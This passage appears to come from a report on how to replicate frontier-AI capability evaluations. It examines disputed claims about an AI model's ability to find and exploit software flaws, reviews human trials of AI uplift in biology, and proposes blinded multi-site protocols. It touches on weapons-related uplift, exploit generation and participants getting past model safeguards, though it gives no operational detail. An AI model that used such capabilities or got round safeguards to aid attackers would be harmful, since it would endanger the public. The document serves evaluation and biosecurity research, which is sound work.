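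AISLE answered its critics by pointing to flaws it had found itself. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort compared public records and found that AISLE and Anthropic each had three FreeBSD security advisories in the same release cycle. He also cited a University of California, Berkeley scoreboard that ranked AISLE first in three of eight categories. Elsewhere he argued that Mythos is not significantly better than much cheaper models at finding unknown flaws. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he added that AISLE had found six flaws in curl after the curl project had scanned its code with Mythos and fixed what the scan found.

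This is better evidence than his original test, because AISLE had to find these flaws in full codebases and the maintainers confirmed them. The curl result is the most useful, since AISLE searched the code after Mythos had. When a critic objected that AISLE had been scanning curl for months, Fort replied that each system had effectively made one attempt at the code in question. Neither side published what its scan cost.

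The FreeBSD tally is weaker. AISLE included an Anthropic advisory from just outside the period, which was generous to Anthropic, but the advisories credit "Claude" without naming a version. Three advisories each are too few to rank the two companies. A company's total also depends on how much it spends, which projects it searches, and how much its staff help, so AISLE's total can show that its system is effective without showing that the cheap models inside it are as good as Mythos. AISLE did rediscover the FreeBSD flaw with a cheap model in an automated search, according to the review, but made no such claim for the harder OpenBSD flaw.

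Outside firms have confirmed only part of Anthropic's larger collection of findings. As of late May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos had produced 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Nobody outside Anthropic had examined the other 21,119. Anthropic says it sends the most severe findings for review first, so the confirmation rate may not apply to the rest.

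Further results are mixed. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes Anthropic research from June in which Mythos turned newly announced flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* placed Mythos 15th of 17 setups at finding one type of web flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records. That ranking compares products more than models, because Semgrep scored Mythos with an AI judge and most of the others with fixed rules, and the Mythos product was looking for many types of flaw at once.

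The evidence as a whole supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation. It also shows that Mythos is very capable at discovery, but not how much of that success Anthropic could have matched by spending the same amount on an older model.

### A protocol that would have settled the dispute sooner

In April, Anthropic could have published Mythos Preview's success rate on the few flaws that software makers had already fixed. For each flaw, it would have needed to report how many runs examined the relevant file, how many found the flaw, and how many raised a false alarm. It could also have run Opus 4.6 the same number of times with the same harness. Semgrep and Vidoc could then have compared their figures with Anthropic's.

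The larger dispute was about whether the model or the surrounding system mattered more. An organiser needs to test each model in each system to answer that.

| | Anthropic's harness | AISLE's system |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April checkpoint | Run A | Run B |
| Best public model, chosen by AISLE | Run C | Run D |

A government institute with access to Mythos, such as AISI, would do all four runs, so Anthropic would not have to give its model to a competitor and AISLE would not have to show Anthropic its software. The institute would choose ten codebases, including some that AI tools had already searched thoroughly, and freeze one version of each. At $10,000 per run on each codebase, using the models would cost $400,000, or 0.4% of the credits Anthropic had promised its partners. Paying skilled people to check the reports would cost more.

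Reviewers would receive the reports without knowing which run produced them. They would count only serious flaws that the software's maintainers confirmed, and record false alarms separately. They would also receive reports on some recently repaired code, because AISLE's models did so badly on such code.

Both sides would agree beforehand on what counts as winning. Anthropic's claim about discovery would hold if Mythos found more confirmed flaws than the public model on at least nine of the ten codebases in each of the two systems. If the models were equally good and there were no ties, Mythos would win that often in a given system about 1% of the time. AISLE's claim would hold if its system beat Anthropic's harness on at least nine codebases with each model. Both claims could be true. If Mythos won in only one system, its advantage would depend on the harness, and neither company could present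 the result as a general one.

Exploitation needs a separate test, and ExploitBench is nearly sufficient for it. The institute would rerun a random sample of the tasks with Mythos and GPT-5.5, testing each model in both the common harness and its developer's own, under the same spending limit. It would score the attempts with the benchmark's program. A reasonable rule would be that Anthropic's claim holds if Mythos fully exploits at least twice as many flaws as its best rival. The published result of 21 against 2 would easily meet that threshold.

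AISI would give each checkpoint at least 40 attempts at the network attacks and print the checkpoint's name beside every score. All the testers would share their prompts, total spending, number of runs and rejected findings with the institute, which would publish everything except details of flaws that could still be exploited. The results for discovery, exploitation and network attacks would be published on the same day under separate headings, so that readers would not mistake a small model's success at recognising a known flaw for a refutation of all three claims.

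## Replicating trials with human participants: help with biology

A claim about cyberattacks can rest on what a model does by itself, because the model can carry out the attack. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work, so claims about misuse usually concern uplift, which is how much the model helps that person. Measuring uplift takes at least two groups of people, one with the model and one without.

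A second team can't rerun such a trial with the same participants because people, unlike a model that starts each run afresh, remember what they have learned. Someone who has spent eight weeks in a laboratory is no longer a novice. The team has to recruit new participants, who may differ from the first ones in education or experience with AI, and its laboratory will have different equipment. The model also becomes outdated quickly. METR (2026) reports that companies launched four new frontier models during one eight-week trial.

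### The main trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with biology to take place in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. It randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked without human guidance, and with a harmless virus, on five tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

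Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also reached most of the intermediate steps more often.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large effect on work that needs only a computer. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and design problems. With models, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. Their headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is actually a ratio of odds; it also appears in a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Ten people supplied the answers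 for six of the eight sets, so the result depends on fewer people than the total of 57 suggests.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study that asked 527 people with little technical training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model and others used a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tool each participant had used. The study found material uplift only for radiological attacks.

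Anthropic's system cards report smaller trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates, who scored 0.64 with model help and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even their best plans were not fully viable.

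The other laboratory study is a pilot that Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran at Los Alamos National Laboratory to find out whether a reasoning model improves practical skill (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, argues that most discussion of AI in biology still treats uplift as a benchmark score.

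| Trial | People | Model | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading mid-2025 models | Internet without AI | Three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks | 5.2% completed them with models, 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | OpenAI's o1 | Internet | Laboratory work with bacteria | Too few people to tell |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several mid-2025 models | Internet without AI | Questions and design problems on a computer | About 17% accuracy with models, 5% without |
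| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | 139 people with basic training | Unreleased frontier model | Search engine | Written attack plan | No material uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates | Mythos Preview | Internet | Written protocol | Score of 0.64 with the model, 0.37 without |

### What a null result rules out

In the Active Site trial, the success rate with models divided by the rate without them was

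(4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79

The standard error of the natural logarithm of this ratio is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.79 and exponentiating gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

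In percentage points, which are more informative for these data, a standard interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. Hong's team reports forecasts of 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points.

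The trial is good evidence against a gain that large from those models, but a doubling from a low base is still quite possible. A doubling would matter if there were many would-be attackers, because twice as many of them would succeed.

The trial was too small because its designers had expected more people to finish, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

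*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with models. The expected rates give 72 per group, close to the number Active Site recruited. If the true rate without models is 6.6% and models double it, each group needs about 347 people, or nearly 700 in all. Hong's team calculates that its trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

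After seeing the results, Hong's team also devised an analysis that combined all five tasks. The team estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site describes the results as a positive trend, which is fair as long as readers remember that the interval includes 1, meaning no effect.

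### Why the trials reach different conclusions

The Active Site trial and the computer-based study both tested novices, with several of the same models, so the tasks probably explain much of the gap between their results. A person can answer a question correctly in one step, but completing the core tasks requires succeeding at three tasks in a row. If help raises the chance of success at each task from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%, and a trial of 153 people would probably be too small to detect the difference.

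Written plans fall between the two kinds of task. An author has to get many steps right, but nobody tests whether the plan works. Experts estimate whether it would, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are projections. An uplift score for plans can also overstate the danger if the model mostly makes the plans longer and more orderly. Zhang's team found that novices with models wrote longer, more structured answers that were slightly less clear.

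The participants' training also matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Novices may not notice when a model is wrong. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, biologists with doctorates gained 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale and students gained 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. A null result with novices therefore can't support the claim that a model doesn't meaningfully help trained people.

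Skill in using the model is a separate matter. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in how to use models before the trial, yet 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. In the computer-based study, some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, but models working alone still often beat novices using models, which suggests that better users would have gained more. Practice alone may not be enough, though, because participants who used models more in the Active Site trial were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

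The time limits also differed. Active Site's participants had up to 156 hours, while the longest computer-based tasks allowed 13 hours. Zhang's team reports that novices with models beat experts on three of four question sets, but those experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

In most of these trials, the comparison group had the internet or a search engine, and two trials blocked AI summaries in search results. This comparison tests whether AI helps at all. But a new model could give large uplift over a search engine and none over its predecessor. A lab deciding on a release may need to know whether its new model helps more than the models people already have, so its trial should include a group using one of those.

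Active Site removed the safety filters, so its result reflects what the models could do without them. In the computer-based study, participants used models with safeguards, and 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because a participant might meet a refusal and not mention it.

Safeguards can also change during a trial. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. If one team had run a trial before that change and another had repeated it afterward, the second team would have given its participants a more helpful product under the same name.

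### Outdated models or misleading benchmarks

The Active Site trial would be weak evidence about current models if its participants failed mainly because the 2025 models gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND by rereading the participants' transcripts and laboratory notebooks. This is the same method as rescoring agents' stored records, applied to people.

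In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces before joining them. Of the 60 participants with access to models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used a wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. This puts the success rate at the bench at about 41%, compared with 21% (12 of the 56) on the original count.

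Choosing the pieces requires only a computer, so some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill began with bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to poorly written prompts. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably optimistic, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it is a strong reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

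The opposing argument is that question-and-answer benchmarks overstate how much models help in practice. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet novices who could use o3 did not complete significantly more of the work. Hong's team points out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary experiments.

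Researchers disagree about how far the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. One result from Active Site supports their view. Without a model or a teacher, 55% of novices learned to grow cells, far more than the designers had expected. But few participants in either group completed the later tasks.

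Both arguments are partly right. High benchmark scores did not lead to completed laboratory work, and current models would probably have prevented some failures. Repeating the same tasks with current models could show how much each point matters. If more people assembled the DNA correctly but few produced the virus, practical skill would be the main remaining barrier. If completion rose at every stage, the weakness of the 2025 models would explain more of the original null result.

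### How labs have decided

Anthropic tightened its safeguards without waiting for a laboratory trial. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons. It said it could not clearly rule out that risk.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined this decision and the biological tests of eight companies. It found that models had quickly reached top scores on most public benchmarks. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence that a model poses little extra risk, but they consider a high score ambiguous. The tests largely left out practical skill and laboratory access.

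Other tests were too vague to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants who had only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. If the scale stopped at 100%, participants using a model could not have reached it, however much the model helped them.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections. These conclusions are consistent because Anthropic acted on a possibility it could not rule out. For the same reason, the later null result did not show that the decision was wrong.

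The latest decisions concern harder work than following a known procedure. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons, drawing on estimates of how long people would have needed without the model. A trial with a comparison group could have measured that time directly, though it would be difficult to recruit two sets of specialists for such work.

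OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 describes a test in which the model carried out several weeks of simulated laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI as saying it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test. Two experts in pandemic science also tried to get the model to produce new ideas for biological threats and judged it weak at doing so. None of the tests Turner describes compares people with and without the model.

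Amazon's threshold is clearer. Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count uplift as material if the gain on at least one measure was statistically significant, after correcting for multiple tests, and was at least 10% of the scale. The gain had to meet both conditions among people who wrote a plan with the model from the start and among people who used it on a second day to revise a plan they had written without it. After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and filters and found that the new version no longer exceeded the limits.

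The rule is strict, so Amazon's result for biology does not mean that the model gave no help. The second comparison is also flawed, because plans may improve with another day's work and no group spent a second day revising its plans without the model. A replication should add such a group.

### A trial across several laboratories

One laboratory would struggle to recruit 700 novices, but five could each recruit 140. The laboratories should share a core protocol and record whatever they can't standardise.

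| Same at every site | Free to vary, but recorded |
|---|---|
| Entry rules and training in using the model | Participants' education and earlier use of AI |
| Harmless tasks, instructions and working hours | Equipment, suppliers and laboratory layout |
| Model checkpoint, tools and safeguard settings | How much each person uses the model |
| Rules for scoring and for people who drop out | Interruptions, shortages and accidental help from staff |

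Each site would first run a pilot without models to check the task's difficulty, since uplift is hard to measure on a task that almost nobody completes. The site would then randomly assign its own participants to the two groups, so that a well-equipped laboratory helps both groups equally.

One laboratory would score all the samples without knowing which site or group they came from. The main outcome would be the furthest step each person reached, because this also uses information from people who didn't finish. Organisers would report full completion separately, because an attacker who gets further but doesn't finish still has no weapon.

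Pooling the sites' data is essential with groups this small. If models doubled completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, a site with 70 people in each group would have about a 37% chance of finding a significant difference. On average, fewer than two of the five sites would find one, and a reader who counted significant results would conclude that the effect had mostly failed to replicate. The combined data would give about a 90% chance of detecting the effect, or somewhat less if it differed between sites. A statistical model that estimates how much the effect varies between sites would account for such differences.

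If organisers pool results as they arrive, they have to plan for repeated checks. When the model has no effect, testing at the usual 5% level after each of five sites reports gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Requiring a *p*-value below about 0.016 at every check lowers this chance to 5%.

Organisers can add a new model to a trial without starting again. In the Active Site trial, participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so the result reflects a changing mixture of models. A better method is to freeze the new model's checkpoint, add a third group for it, and randomly assign new participants to the internet, the old model or the new one. Organisers would compare the new model only with internet users who joined in the same period, because search tools and people's familiarity with AI change over time. Testing two models this way takes three groups instead of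 the four needed for two separate trials.

METR proposes running a trial of this kind continuously in periods that need constant evidence, and running laboratory trials about every six months otherwise. It estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. At that rate, five sites would cost about $9.5 million. Skilled staff are the greater constraint, since the first trial took four people more than a year.

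Labs would still release models between trials, so they would use the results to check whether their quicker tests predict practical help. METR notes that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so the trial for such a model would have to come before release.
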